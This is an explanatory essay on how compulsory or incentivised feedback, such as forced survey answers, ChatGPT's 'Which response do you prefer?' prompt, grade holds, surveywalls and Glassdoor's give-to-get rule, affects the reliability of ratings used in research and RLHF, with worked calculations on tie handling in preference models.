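Dropout is more selective in some studies than in others. In *Web-Based Research in Psychology* (2021), Reips reports that Musch and Reips (2000) found an average dropout rate of 34% in web experiments, and cites Zhou and Fishbach (2016) on how selective dropout can lead to surprising but false conclusions. In the survey of 625 students, dropout among those who had seen the error message jumped by 7.5 points at a question about what they would change in their partner, and by 8.7 points at one about sexually transmitted diseases. Whether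 people leave at such questions probably depends on what they would have had to write. In Vienna, Stieger and colleagues found that men and women dropped out at different rates when questions were optional, and that forcing answers eliminated this difference. So a compulsory form can retain a different mix of people from an optional one, and in that case it kept the proportions of men and women closer to those at the start.

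Sometimes dropout is unrelated to people's answers. *Real-World Evidence Shows Gaps in Awareness, Medical Help-Seeking, and Diagnosis* reports a survey of 3,546 people about symptoms of period pain and premenstrual syndrome. Among those who answered the early question on pain, its intensity was almost unrelated to whether they finished (a correlation of 0.035). But only about 6% of people left the questionnaire, and the pain question did not measure annoyance with the form.

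There is some evidence that an irritating obstacle can reduce participation in a study without improving the data. Some researchers have welcomed dropout because they think it removes unmotivated people, who would give poor answers anyway. Göritz and Stieger tested a version of this idea in *The high-hurdle technique put to the test* (2008) by making the first page of a study load slowly. The longer the delay, the fewer people took part, but those who did gave no better data and were just as likely to drop out later. The study tested a slow page rather than compulsory questions, so its evidence about them is indirect.

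### Whether to let people say "don't know"

A form can require a response and still include "don't know" or "prefer not to answer" among the choices. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) describes two opposing views of such options. Many experienced survey researchers expect them to reduce noise, because people without a real opinion no longer feel pressed to produce one. But according to the theory of satisficing, some people who do have an opinion may choose "don't know" because it is an acceptable answer that takes no thought.

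Both effects can occur in the same set of ratings. Suppose 100 people must rate a chatbot's answer, and 64 like it, 16 dislike it and 20 have no view. Approval among those with a view is 80%. Without a "don't know" button, measured approval is 74% if the 20 click at random and 84% if they all click thumbs-up. If they press the button instead, they aren't counted, and measured approval is the correct 80%. But if half of the people who dislike the answer also press "don't know", perhaps because a thumbs-down opens a form asking for reasons, measured approval becomes 64 out of 72, or 89%, which is further from 80% than either result without the button.

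The evidence is mixed. Décieux and colleagues report that De Leeuw, Hox and Boevé (2015) found that an explicit option to decline increased missing data and often made the remaining answers less reliable, which supports Krosnick's concern. Albaum and colleagues found a trade-off between the quantity and quality of information.

Décieux and colleagues reply that people may not know the answer, and that they make one up if the form gives them no way to say so. Reips lists the lack of such an option as a typical error in online questionnaires, especially for sensitive questions. The survey of 625 students provides some support. At the end, students reported how many questions they had not answered honestly. Among those who had to answer, 24.3% admitted to at least one false answer, compared with 13.0% of those who had to answer but could choose an option to decline. The option lost few answers,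 since students used it for an average of 1.7 questions out of about 100, while those who were free to skip left 1.3 blank.

Oddly, people who could leave questions blank admitted to more dishonesty (20.7%) than those who were shown an option to decline. Perhaps the first group did not realise they could skip. Décieux and colleagues suggest that students are so used to compulsory questions that they answer everything automatically. If so, a rating prompt that users can dismiss may still feel compulsory unless the option to dismiss it is easy to see. All of these figures depend on people reporting their own dishonesty truthfully, and they leave out everyone who quit before the end.

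In the Trier survey, the "not specified" option may have mainly attracted people with something to admit. The group offered it had almost the same share of denials as the group that could skip the question, but fewer admissions (20.7% instead of 26.4%). The difference is small enough to be chance. If those who chose the option did have something to admit, leaving them out of the calculation would make offences look rarer than they were. Similarly, a developer who discards "don't know" ratings risks underestimating how many users are dissatisfied.

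Whether a "don't know" option helps depends on why users hesitate. If they haven't yet checked a factual answer, "don't know" is the accurate response, and requiring a thumbs up or down makes them guess. On a matter of taste, such as whether a poem is any good, most users probably have at least a faint preference, and the option is more likely to let them avoid thinking about it.

A milder alternative to compulsion is a form that flags a blank answer once and then lets the person continue. Al Baghal and Lynn (2014) found that this reminder worked much better straight after the missed question than at the end of the questionnaire, and brought the number of blanks close to that in face-to-face interviews. In the comparison by de Leeuw and co-authors, letting people skip a question and then following up with a polite request produced the highest response rates, higher than showing an option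 to decline from the start.

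## Choosing between two answers with no option for "neither"

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same message and asks, "Which response do you prefer?" The user can pick the first or the second, but has no button for "they are the same" or "both are bad". A user with no preference has to make one up or find a way to avoid answering.

### The prompt in ChatGPT

The comparison is a form of A/B test, in which a company tries a change on some of its users. An example in the RLHF Book shows answers from two test versions of ChatGPT. *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum from the time of GPT-4o, quotes a prompt that begins, "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT."

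Other forum posts describe how people deal with the prompt. They come from users annoyed enough to complain, so they can't show how common each problem is. *Stupid Feature* is undated but still calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in February 2024. The user who posted it had to choose between two answers that were practically the same except for a capital letter at the start, and at other times between two wrong answers.

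In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, also undated, a programmer wanted to test two pieces of code before voting. The whole answer acted as a button, so trying to copy the code counted as a vote. This may have been a bug, because another user of the same browser could copy code normally. A later reply pointed out that both answers stay in the conversation, so the user can test them after voting. But a user who finds that the chosen code fails may be unable to correct the vote. According to *Constraining Participation* (2024), an analysis of ChatGPT's feedback features, the interface did not let people change their feedback over time.

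Some users click only to get rid of the prompt. In *I like the way you had it before*, posted no later than January 2025, a user reports that they used to click "1" at once to dismiss it. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, from May 2025 or earlier, David Young complains that an iPad cuts off the edges of both answers. When short of time, Young skips both or picks one at random. The user who quoted the prompt's wording deletes the whole chat when the prompt appears.

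Young's account implies that users could skip the comparison in at least one version of the interface. In *A/B test killing the vibe*, a user asks how to turn the comparisons off, and the reply offers no way to do so. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that users who have opted out of training can still choose to give feedback, which suggests that the company regards feedback as voluntary. The prompt has been in use for a long time. In *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"*, users report losing parts of a conversation after voting, and one complains that the fault has lasted more than a year. But the posts describe several versions of the interface, and they do not establish whether users can skip the comparison in the current one.

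Similarly, Google may occasionally show users of AI Studio, its site for developers, two answers and ask them to choose, according to its *Feedback policies*. In *Can someone please tell me how to stop*, posted in July 2026 or earlier, the user Vax_Gax_Lax_Bax_Max reported getting two answers almost every fifth time.

When both answers are bad, the user can still correctly pick the better one, but the developer does not learn that both failed. A choice between identical answers contains no information about their quality.

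Some studies give raters separate buttons for these cases. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, "tie", or "both bad / cannot judge". *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes indifference from not yet having a preference. In that study, 360 people judged text summaries and image colours through six interfaces, all with an "I don't know" button. One interface made people rank the options without ties, so some people who pressed the button there may have seen no difference between the options.

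### What happens to the votes of people with no preference

Suppose that 40% of users prefer answer A, 20% prefer B and 40% see no difference. The score gap that a Bradley–Terry model learns is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's votes divided by B's. It depends on what the undecided do:

| The undecided 40% | Votes for A and B | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |
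| Do not count | 40 to 20 | 0.69 |
| All pick A | 80 to 20 | 1.39 |
| All pick B | 40 to 60 | −0.41 |

Splitting the undecided votes evenly moves the result closer to a draw, because it adds the same number of votes to both sides. Leaving them out exaggerates A's lead, because it discards the evidence that many people found the answers equally good.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry model that takes ties into account. Rao and Kupper published it in 1967. If Δ is A's score minus B's, then

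P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + θ × exp(−Δ))

P(B preferred) = 1/(1 + θ × exp(Δ))

and the remaining probability is that of a tie. The number θ is at least 1 and describes how readily people call a tie. If θ is 1, nobody does, and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

In the example, A's 40% gives θ × exp(−Δ) = 1.5, and B's 20% gives θ × exp(Δ) = 4. Multiplying the two gives θ² = 6, so θ is about 2.45. Dividing the second by the first gives exp(2Δ) ≈ 2.67, so Δ is about 0.49. Compared with this Δ, the gap estimated from the forced vote is 17% too small, and the gap estimated by leaving out the undecided is 41% too large.

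Liu and colleagues prove a general result for the forced vote. If people who see a tie choose at random, the gap that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns is

Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−Δ))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so it shrinks the gap. Its size never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.36 in the example. The learned gap rises steadily with the true one, so the better answer still gets the higher score.

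Gaps shrink by the largest percentage when two answers are close. For small gaps, the formula implies that this percentage is roughly the square of the share of people who would call two equally good answers a tie. With θ at 2.45, that share is 42%, so small gaps shrink by about 18%. A true gap of 3 shrinks by 11%.

Liu and colleagues argue that ties are common, citing a dataset of human choices that Anthropic published for RLHF. Earlier researchers had trained ten reward models on it, and for many pairs the average gap between the two answers' scores was close to zero. In one such pair, a user asks for help with a running routine. One answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Few people would care which they got. But a gap near zero can also mean that people disagree strongly. Another such pair has two quite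 different answers about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, and raters may well have had firm but conflicting preferences.

The proof also depends on undecided users choosing at random, and the forum posts give some reason to doubt this. A user who always clicks "1" favours whichever answer comes first. If the developer randomises the order, these clicks cancel out and the vote is still 60 to 40. But randomising the order does not help if undecided users tend to choose the longer answer. The vote is then 80 to 20 when A is longer and 40 to 60 when B is longer, and in the second case the model learns that the worse answer is better.

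People can have such habits without knowing it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned the pair's position as a reason.

Liu and colleagues propose correcting for missing ties in a dataset by subtracting the expected shrinkage during training. This works only if the developer has a good estimate of θ and undecided people really did choose at random. In the researchers' experiments, models trained on data with ties did better than models trained without them, but AI models had labelled those ties because few human datasets contain any.

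### How often people see no difference

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two AI models, lets people vote for a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed pairs of models with at least 200 votes that weren't ties. In the median pair, 11.4% of all votes were ties. Among closely matched pairs, where the winner took no more than 60% of the non-tie votes, the median was 21.1%. Ties tended to be more common when the winner's lead was smaller (correlation −0.575).

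Ties are therefore most common where the models are hardest to separate, as the tie model predicts. If 21% is also a fair estimate for two equally good answers, and undecided voters choose at random, forcing a choice would shrink small gaps by only 4 or 5%. If the same 21% of voters followed a systematic habit instead, they could distort the results far more.

Arena's rates may not carry over to ChatGPT. Visitors go to Arena to compare models, often from different companies. ChatGPT's prompt interrupts people who came for something else, and it may show them two versions that differ very little. Both differences make it likely that more ChatGPT users would choose a tie if they could.

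*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. Its 87 participants compared answers to real questions they had asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. The scale ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Participants chose the middle in 148 of 821 comparisons (18%), even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

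### Whether the preference lasts

A slight preference may be little more than a guess, so the person might choose differently on another day. Ten participants in the memory study returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. Because of this, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

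These numbers are too small to support much. The 75 judgments came from only ten people, and a difference this large would appear about one time in six even if strong and slight preferences were equally stable. Besides the 58.6% that stayed the same, the other 41.4% may include answers of "about the same" as well as reversals. Still, a prompt that asks only for A or B doesn't let the developer tell slight preferences from strong ones, which would matter if slight preferences do turn out to be less stable.

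People can also lose track of a choice within seconds. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied this by using a method in which researchers secretly switch a person's choice and see whether they notice. In the original choice-blindness experiment, which introduced this method, people chose between faces and noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each read 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's dataset and picked the better answer in each pair. After each of ten choices, Wu showed the person one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain why. On four of the ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

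Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. One of them had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The share of participants who noticed was probably higher than 9%, because AI raters looked only for explicit statements that the answer on the page was not the one the participant had chosen. Some participants may have suspected a fault in the website and said nothing, and some gave explanations that fitted their original choice better than the answer displayed. When all such signs are included, along with replies to a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness.

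Even if no rater noticed that their choices had been switched, this would not prove that the original choices were arbitrary. A person can compare two answers carefully, prefer one for good reasons and forget which it was after reading a dozen more. In a normal rating task, the developer records the first click and nobody switches it.

However, participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, which separately suggests that many of the choices were weak. They had no tie button either, and did not say how strong each preference was. The experiment therefore can't show whether people overlook switches between answers they feel strongly about, or mainly between answers they can hardly tell apart.

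The result casts doubt on checking forced choices by asking raters for their reasons. Wu found that explanations of switched choices were about as long as explanations of genuine choices and took about as much time to write. A plausible reason is therefore weak evidence that the rater ever had the preference.

### The case for forcing a pick

Forcing a pick gives the developer a usable label from every comparison. It also removes the option of a tie, which raters who have a preference might otherwise choose to avoid working it out, as people can with "don't know" in a survey. And a ChatGPT user needs only one answer to continue, so choosing between two is not an artificial task.

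More labels do not always mean more information. Lee gives a rule for how many votes it takes to detect that one model is better, with a 90% chance of success:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

where δ is the winner's share of the vote minus one half. In the example with 40% undecided, a forced vote split evenly gives A 60%, so δ is 0.10 and the developer needs about 263 comparisons. With a tie button, A gets two thirds of the remaining votes, so δ is 0.167 and 95 such votes are enough. Since 60% of people cast one, that takes about 158 comparisons. In this case the forced votes of the undecided make the test less efficient, because they are pure noise.

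The result changes if undecided people lean towards the better answer. Forcing them to choose becomes more efficient once about 57% of them would pick it. The case for forcing a choice therefore depends largely on whether people who would press "tie" still have some sense of which answer is better.

AI judges, which developers often use in place of human raters, seem to have a preference even when they would call a tie. *GenArena* (2026) compared two versions of an AI judge of generated images on pairs where people had seen a clear winner. The version that could call a tie did so on nearly 40% of the pairs and named the right winner on only 54.9%. The version that had to choose was right on 83.9%. If the judge's other verdicts stayed the same, it was right on a little over 70% of the pairs it had been calling ties, well above the 57% in the example. But this test leaves out pairs that people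 considered equal, where a forced choice has no right answer.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its AI judge first scored each answer separately, using only about 20 values, so many pairs got equal scores. The researchers then had the judge directly compare the answers in 3,662 pairs where the scores were equal but one answer was better. It chose one answer 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. This supports comparing answers directly over scoring them separately, but it does not show that a tie button does harm.

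Human raters may behave differently, and one group of experts ranked consistently even with a tie button. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings by rating each from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs with "A wins", "tie" or "B wins". The experts agreed more closely when comparing (0.795) than when rating (0.697), on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. The study had no group without a tie button, so it can't show whether forcing a choice would have produced even closer agreement. Experts who agree to judge paintings are also less likely to press "tie" out of laziness than someone whose work a pop-up has just interrupted.

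A compromise is to forbid ties but record how strong the preference is. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) used a four-point scale for pairs of screen designs, with a strong and a mild option on each side and no neutral option. An undecided rater still has to pick one design but can mark the preference as mild, and the developer can give that vote less weight.

Another approach is to let people decline before they see the answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chat app that periodically invites users to compare two models and lets them skip the comparison before either answer appears. People who skip at that point can't be reacting to two answers that are both bad or look the same, so skipping doesn't selectively remove those pairs from the data. People who accept may still have no preference, so the buttons they are offered matter as much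 as before.

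## Feedback as the price of access

Some services require users to give feedback before they can get something they want, such as a grade, a news article or a list of salaries. The service can check that a user has answered, but it usually can't tell whether the answer is sincere. Any answer gives the user access, so users can save time by answering carelessly.

Students in the German surveys could leave without losing anything, but when students must complete a form to see their grades, closing it means waiting for the grades. If the reward is valuable enough, almost everyone should therefore stay in the sample, including people who answer only to get it.

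### Grades held back until students evaluate a course

At the medical school of the Lebanese American University, third-year students work in seven clinical placements, such as surgery and psychiatry. They rate each one on 13 statements, from "strongly disagree" (1 point) to "strongly agree" (5 points), for a maximum total of 65. The evaluation was voluntary until 2015, when the school began requiring students to complete it before they could receive their grades. *Voluntary vs. compulsory student evaluation of clerkships* (Aoun Bahous, Salameh and colleagues, 2018) compares the last voluntary year with the first six months of the new rule.

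| | Voluntary | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Forms returned | 192 of 343 (56%) | 171 of 171 (100%) |
| Average rating (out of 65) | 53.19 | 52.90 |
| Forms with a written comment | 22.9% | 24.6% |

Ratings of one placement, obstetrics and gynaecology, fell from 56.6 to 50.3. With seven placements compared, chance alone would produce a difference this unlikely in at least one of them about one time in eight. The other ratings hardly changed, and an administrator who looked only at the averages could conclude that the rule had done no harm.

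In December 2015 the researchers added an absurd statement to the middle of the form: "The clerkship helped me in my application to the bank". Of the 43 students who filled in the form, 14 agreed or strongly agreed. An anonymous paper survey of the whole class about the statement then confirmed that the students who agreed had not been paying attention. Students who had noticed the statement thought it was a technical fault.

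The voluntary group never saw this statement, so nobody knows how many volunteers would also have agreed with it. The 14 students' answers show that a third of the compulsory forms were filled in carelessly, but not that compulsion was the cause. The true share of careless forms may be higher, because the test misses anyone who clicked "disagree" without reading.

### Why the average hid the careless forms

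Suppose a share c of students fill in the form without reading it. If H is the average rating from students who read the form and K is the average from those who don't, then

measured average = (1 − c) × H + c × K

A student who clicks "agree" on all 13 statements gives each one 4 points, for a total of 52. The volunteers averaged 53.2. If a third of the class clicked "agree" throughout and the rest rated as the volunteers did, the class average would be 52.8, a difference too small to notice. The 14 students who agreed with the bank statement averaged 50.9. Random clicking would have given them about 39, so they seem to have stayed near "agree".

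Careless ratings shrink the differences between placements. If a bad placement deserves a 40 but a third of the students give it 52 without reading, it gets a 44, and the gap between it and a typical placement shrinks from 13.2 points to 8.8. As long as careless students rate all placements alike, the gap shrinks to (1 − c) of its true size, whatever the value of K. In the Lebanese data, the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated placements fell from 6.9 points to 5.6, but with so few students this could easily be chance.

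A standard check on questionnaires also failed to pick out the careless forms. Cronbach's alpha measures how well answers to different items on a form agree with one another, up to a maximum of 1, so someone who clicks the same column throughout looks very consistent. Alpha was 0.946 for students who passed the test and 0.944 for those who failed it.

Compulsion did have one benefit that the researchers overlook, which is that it almost doubled the number of comments per student asked. The share of forms with comments stayed near 25%, and they count its failure to rise as a disappointment. But the kind of student who used to volunteer now made up only 56% of the sample, so the share would have fallen to about 13% if only those students had written comments. This suggests that some of the students who would have stayed silent had something to say.

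### Larger reforms in Israel and Jordan

Ariel University Center in Israel required students to complete an evaluation before they could sit the exam. Davidovitch and Soen (2011), in *Student Surveys And Their Applications In Promoting Academic Quality In Higher Education*, compared about 46,000 assessments from the year when evaluation was voluntary with 103,164 from the year when it was compulsory, using only instructors who taught the same courses in both. Overall ratings did not change significantly, despite critics' predictions that students would take revenge with low ratings. Two narrower ratings, for encouraging questions and for how well lectures matched tutorials, were slightly lower in the compulsory year, although the article's discussion describes the differences as increases.

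This is good evidence against widespread revenge, which would have pulled the average down. It is weak evidence about carelessness, because the form didn't test attention. Students could leave questions blank, and 20% handed in partly completed forms. Davidovitch and Soen take this to mean that most students were serious about the task. In Lebanon, however, students who had not read the form still filled it in, so a complete form is weak evidence of attention. A student who leaves a question blank may be more honest than one who answers without reading.

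Al Hussein Technical University in Jordan made its compulsory evaluations voluntary. *Course Evaluation Models in Higher Education* (2026) reports that the number of respondents fell to about a fifth, while average scores for instructors barely changed. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, rose by 14.4%. The formula predicts a rise when careless raters leave, but extremity bias among the remaining volunteers would also widen the spread, as would the greater noise in averages based on fewer students.

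The university also looked at written comments. Under the compulsory system, every respondent wrote a comment, but only about 25% of the comments were meaningful. Under the voluntary system, about 60% wrote one, and 52% of those were meaningful. The study concludes that voluntary feedback is more focused and authentic.

The compulsory system produced more useful comments in total. For every 100 students who responded under that system, about 20 responded under the new one, and the number of meaningful comments fell from 25 to about 6. The old system also produced 75 useless comments that somebody had to sort out. An instructor with a small class might still prefer it, while someone who feeds all the comments into an automatic summary might prefer the new one. The university shortened the form when it changed systems, which may explain some of the improvement in quality.

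Stanford has a grade hold that students can lift without giving an opinion. According to Stanford's *Online Course Evaluations*, clicking "Opt Out" on the first page of a form releases a student's grades just as submitting an evaluation would. (Business school courses are an exception.) Students who neither opt out nor submit an evaluation get their grades the day after evaluations close. Such a hold works mainly as a hard-to-ignore reminder. It can prompt students who forgot to respond, and it lets those with nothing to say get their grades without making up a rating.

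### A question in front of an article

In 2012 Google began putting survey questions in front of articles on news sites and other websites. Readers who answered could read the article. Those who refused could leave or do something else, such as pay for a subscription. The client who set the question paid Google, and Google paid the publisher. Google (2018) calls this a "surveywall". Google ended the service in November 2022.

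An article is a smaller reward than a grade. Only about 25% of readers who saw a survey answered at least one question, so much selection error remained. Google also acknowledged the risk of careless answers, since people who had to answer a survey to reach an article "may just want to see that content".

Pew Research Center (2012) compared the surveywall's results with those of its own telephone polls on 48 questions. The median difference was 3 percentage points. The mean was 6, because the results for several questions differed by 10 to 21 points.

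| | Telephone | Surveywall |
|---|---|---|
| Own their home | 63% | 63% |
| Own a tablet | 24% | 25% |
| Own a smartphone | 55% | 39% |
| Have looked for health information online | 71% | 52% |
| Favour same-sex marriage | 48% | 59% |
| Approve of letting some immigrants brought to the US as children stay | 63% | 52% |

Some of these differences arise because people on the telephone could volunteer that they didn't know, while many surveywall questions didn't offer that choice. When only people who gave an opinion are counted, the difference on same-sex marriage shrinks from 11 points to 7, but the one on immigration grows from 11 to about 14.

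Telephone polls can also be less accurate than surveywalls. In Pew's telephone poll, 34% of internet users said they had contacted a public official in the past year, compared with 18% on the surveywall. A large government survey gave a figure closer to the surveywall's. Telephone polls tend to reach people who are unusually active in public life, so the surveywall may have done better here because it reached people who would never agree to a long interview.

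Google tested its surveys by comparing answers with trusted benchmark figures from larger surveys. In 2012 the average error was 3.25 points, according to Research Live's *Behind the scenes at Google Consumer Surveys*. That test had only three questions, on whether households used video on demand, a digital video recorder or a satellite dish. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys*, Sostek (2019) asked 21 questions on a wider range of topics and found an average error of 8.7 points.

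On the same 21 questions, panels of people who had signed up to take surveys were off by 8.3 points. In a later study with a different set of 28, Pew Research Center (2023) found an error of 5.8 points for such panels and 2.6 for panels that recruit members at random. The surveywall was therefore about as accurate as other cheap online surveys and probably less accurate than expensive ones.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the wall, because none of them put the same questions to similar readers who faced no wall. Much of the error probably came from who the readers were. Sostek found that the surveywall's sample had far too many people with university degrees.

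### How many readers paid attention

Santoso, Stein and Stevenson (2016), in *Survey Experiments with Google Consumer Surveys*, came closer to measuring how the wall affected answers. They called the setting "potentially coercive" and looked for signs that readers were not cooperating. Between 25% and 42% of respondents chose "don't know", compared with a typical 8.2% in other web surveys, though these answers at least do not add false opinions to the data.

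They also repeated four well-known experiments in which changing the wording changes people's answers. In one, they asked some people whether the government spends too little on "welfare" and others whether it spends too little on "assistance to the poor". On the surveywall, 25% said "too little" about welfare and 49% about assistance to the poor, a difference of 24 points. They then asked which policy area the question had been about, and about three quarters answered correctly. The difference was 28 points among those who passed this check and 12 among those who failed.

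People who haven't read a question cannot respond to its wording, so their answers reduce the difference between the two versions. All four experiments gave the expected result on the surveywall, but the effects were smaller than in most earlier studies. The reduction was largest for the most complicated question, a puzzle about a disease outbreak, where the surveywall produced a difference of 25 points, compared with 32 to 60 in earlier studies.

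The same would happen if a chatbot made users rate an answer before they could send the next message. Users who had not read the answer would give it the same rating whether it was good or bad. Ratings of long answers would probably be the least reliable, because long answers take the most work to judge.

### Why simple facts may survive better than opinions

People who own their home know it without thinking, so a true answer takes no more effort than a false one, and a reader in a hurry has no reason to give a false one. Someone who has never thought about trade with China has to form an opinion on the spot, and clicking at random is much quicker. Answers about opinions are also more likely than answers about facts to depend on the wording and the choices offered.

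Pew's questions about the 2010 US health care law show how much the answer choices can matter. Just after the Supreme Court upheld most of the law, a surveywall question with two choices found 38% approving and 62% disapproving. A version that added "not sure" found 33% approving, 37% disapproving and 30% not sure, so disapproval was 25 points lower and approval only 5. The two versions did not run at exactly the same time, so opinion may have moved a little, but most people with no firm view seem to have been clicking "disapprove" to reach their article.

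The evidence for a divide between facts and opinions is mixed. Several of the largest differences in Pew's comparison concern facts, including smartphone ownership, though the wording of the question seems to have caused that difference. When the surveywall asked what type of phone people had and listed the main kinds, 53% picked a smartphone, close to the telephone result of 55%. Recognising one's own phone in a list is easier than deciding whether it counts as a "smartphone". Sostek also found large errors on simple questions about technology, such as whether people send text messages.

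People required to give feedback may be more likely to answer truthfully when the truthful answer is easy to give, and facts are often easier to report than opinions. A chatbot that requires feedback might therefore get more reliable answers by asking a programmer "Did the code run?" instead of "How good was this answer?", provided the programmer has already run the code.

### Glassdoor's rule that readers must contribute

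Glassdoor is a website where employees review their employers and report their salaries. Under its "give to get" policy, a first-time visitor who has viewed three items, such as a review and two salaries, must contribute something before seeing more. *Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017) compared more than 116,000 reviews, some from people who had faced this rule and the rest from a matched group who had not.

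The rule reduced the share of one-star reviews by 3.6 percentage points and that of five-star reviews by 2.1. The share of three-star reviews rose by 2.6 points and that of four-star reviews by 2.9. Chamberlain concludes that the rule produces a more balanced picture by drawing in people with moderate views.

Glassdoor published this study of its own policy, and the company depends on the reviews that the policy brings in. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, by Marinescu, Klein, Chamberlain and colleagues, gives a fuller account. They found that about 24% of Glassdoor's employer reviews came from people who had just encountered the rule. In their sample of 188,623 reviews, voluntary reviews were again more extreme. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, the share of one-star reviews was 1.4 percentage points higher among voluntary reviews, and the share of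 five-star reviews was 4.3 points higher.

Both analyses find fewer extreme reviews under the rule, but they differ on whether the drop was larger among the highest or the lowest ratings, and so on whether the average rose or fell. Chamberlain's figures imply that the rule raised the average rating by about 0.06 stars, while Marinescu and colleagues find that reviews written under the rule were 0.035 stars lower. Both effects are tiny, but the difference suggests that the exact numbers depend on which reviews the researchers included and how they matched the reviewers.

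More moderate ratings could reflect better coverage, as Chamberlain concludes, but they could also reflect less effort. Someone who only wants to see salaries can click three or four stars and move on, and many people doing this would produce the same shift toward moderate ratings. Employers may also encourage staff to post praise, which would add five-star reviews to the voluntary group. Part of the difference between the groups would then reflect problems with the voluntary reviews.

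Neither analysis can separate these explanations, because nobody knows what the reviewers privately thought. Karaman's hotel study had private ratings to compare with the public ones, and the Lebanese study had the bank statement, but the Glassdoor data included neither. The answer matters to job seekers because the rule changes which industries look better. Consulting ranks above advertising and marketing in reviews written under the rule, but below them in voluntary reviews.

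Marinescu and colleagues ran an experiment with 639 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Some could decline to rate their main employer, while the others had to give a rating or lose their payment of 20 cents. Nobody in the second group refused, and the researchers treated these ratings as the best available measure of what employees really think.

The experiment gives some reason to doubt that. Among people who had to rate, those who first read that their review would help others make good decisions gave lower ratings than those who didn't read this message. Since nobody dropped out of either group, selection cannot explain the difference. The message changed what people reported, and it isn't obvious which group's ratings were closer to what its members privately thought.

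### App stores and AI products

Apple and Google limit this kind of trade in their app stores. Apple's App Store Review Guidelines have long barred apps from forcing people to rate or review them to use a function or see content. Google's Play Store policy bars developers from inflating their ratings through incentives, which would seem to cover access in return for a good rating. These rules protect the public star ratings that help people choose an app. It is less clear that they would stop a developer from demanding a thumbs-up on one chatbot answer before giving the next, because a thumbs-up rates the answer rather than the app.

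The major chatbots are not known to require feedback in exchange for access. ChatGPT comes closest when it asks users to choose between two answers, at least for users who find no way to skip the request. Chatbot Arena has a milder requirement. Visitors must vote before it reveals the names of the two competing models, so someone who mainly wants to know the names can click any of the buttons.

Yupp, a comparison site that launched in 2025, explicitly traded access for feedback. Users spent credits to question AI models and earned credits by saying which answer they preferred. This gave them a reason to state a preference even when they had none.

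## Approval when criticism has a social cost

People can get past a grade hold or a surveywall by giving any answer, but social pressure affects which answer they give. Criticism, unlike praise, may embarrass them in front of whoever is asking, harm the person they are rating, or provoke that person into retaliating.

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for saying in public what one does not believe in private. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people weigh the satisfaction of speaking honestly against how others will treat them for it. That treatment depends on what everyone else appears to think. A policy that most people privately dislike can therefore keep its public support for years, because each person hears only what the others say in public.

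Preference falsification, or misstating one's views to avoid social disapproval, causes reporting error in ratings. It usually inflates approval but can also hide it, for example when an employee pretends to dislike a chatbot that colleagues despise. Dissatisfied people may instead say nothing, which causes selection error because their views are missing from the ratings.

### Embarrassment in front of an interviewer

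Survey researchers measure how embarrassment affects answers by changing who or what asks the question. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a live interviewer, a recorded voice or a web form, then checked their answers against university records. Graduates who used the web form admitted more embarrassing facts about their studies and answered more accurately than those who spoke to an interviewer, and the recorded voice fell in between.

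Opinions are harder to check because no office keeps records of them. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, reports that the Pew Research Center compared answers given by telephone and on the web. On the telephone, satisfaction with family life was 18 percentage points higher, and the share who said that gay men and lesbians face a lot of discrimination was 14 points higher. Answering the second question doesn't involve praising anyone, so people seem to have given the answer they expected a listener to approve of. The comparison can't prove that the web answers were closer to people's private views, though the graduates' records make that likely.

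Most chatbot ratings are clicks on a screen, so they resemble answers on a web form. But company staff who sit beside people testing a product could influence their answers as an interviewer would, and so could a manager who asks a team how they like the new assistant.

### Politeness to computers

A chatbot can also ask users for their opinion of it. Reeves and Nass (1996) write that if one of them telephoned a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably be polite, and might be less positive if someone else called. They report that people are polite to computers in the same way.

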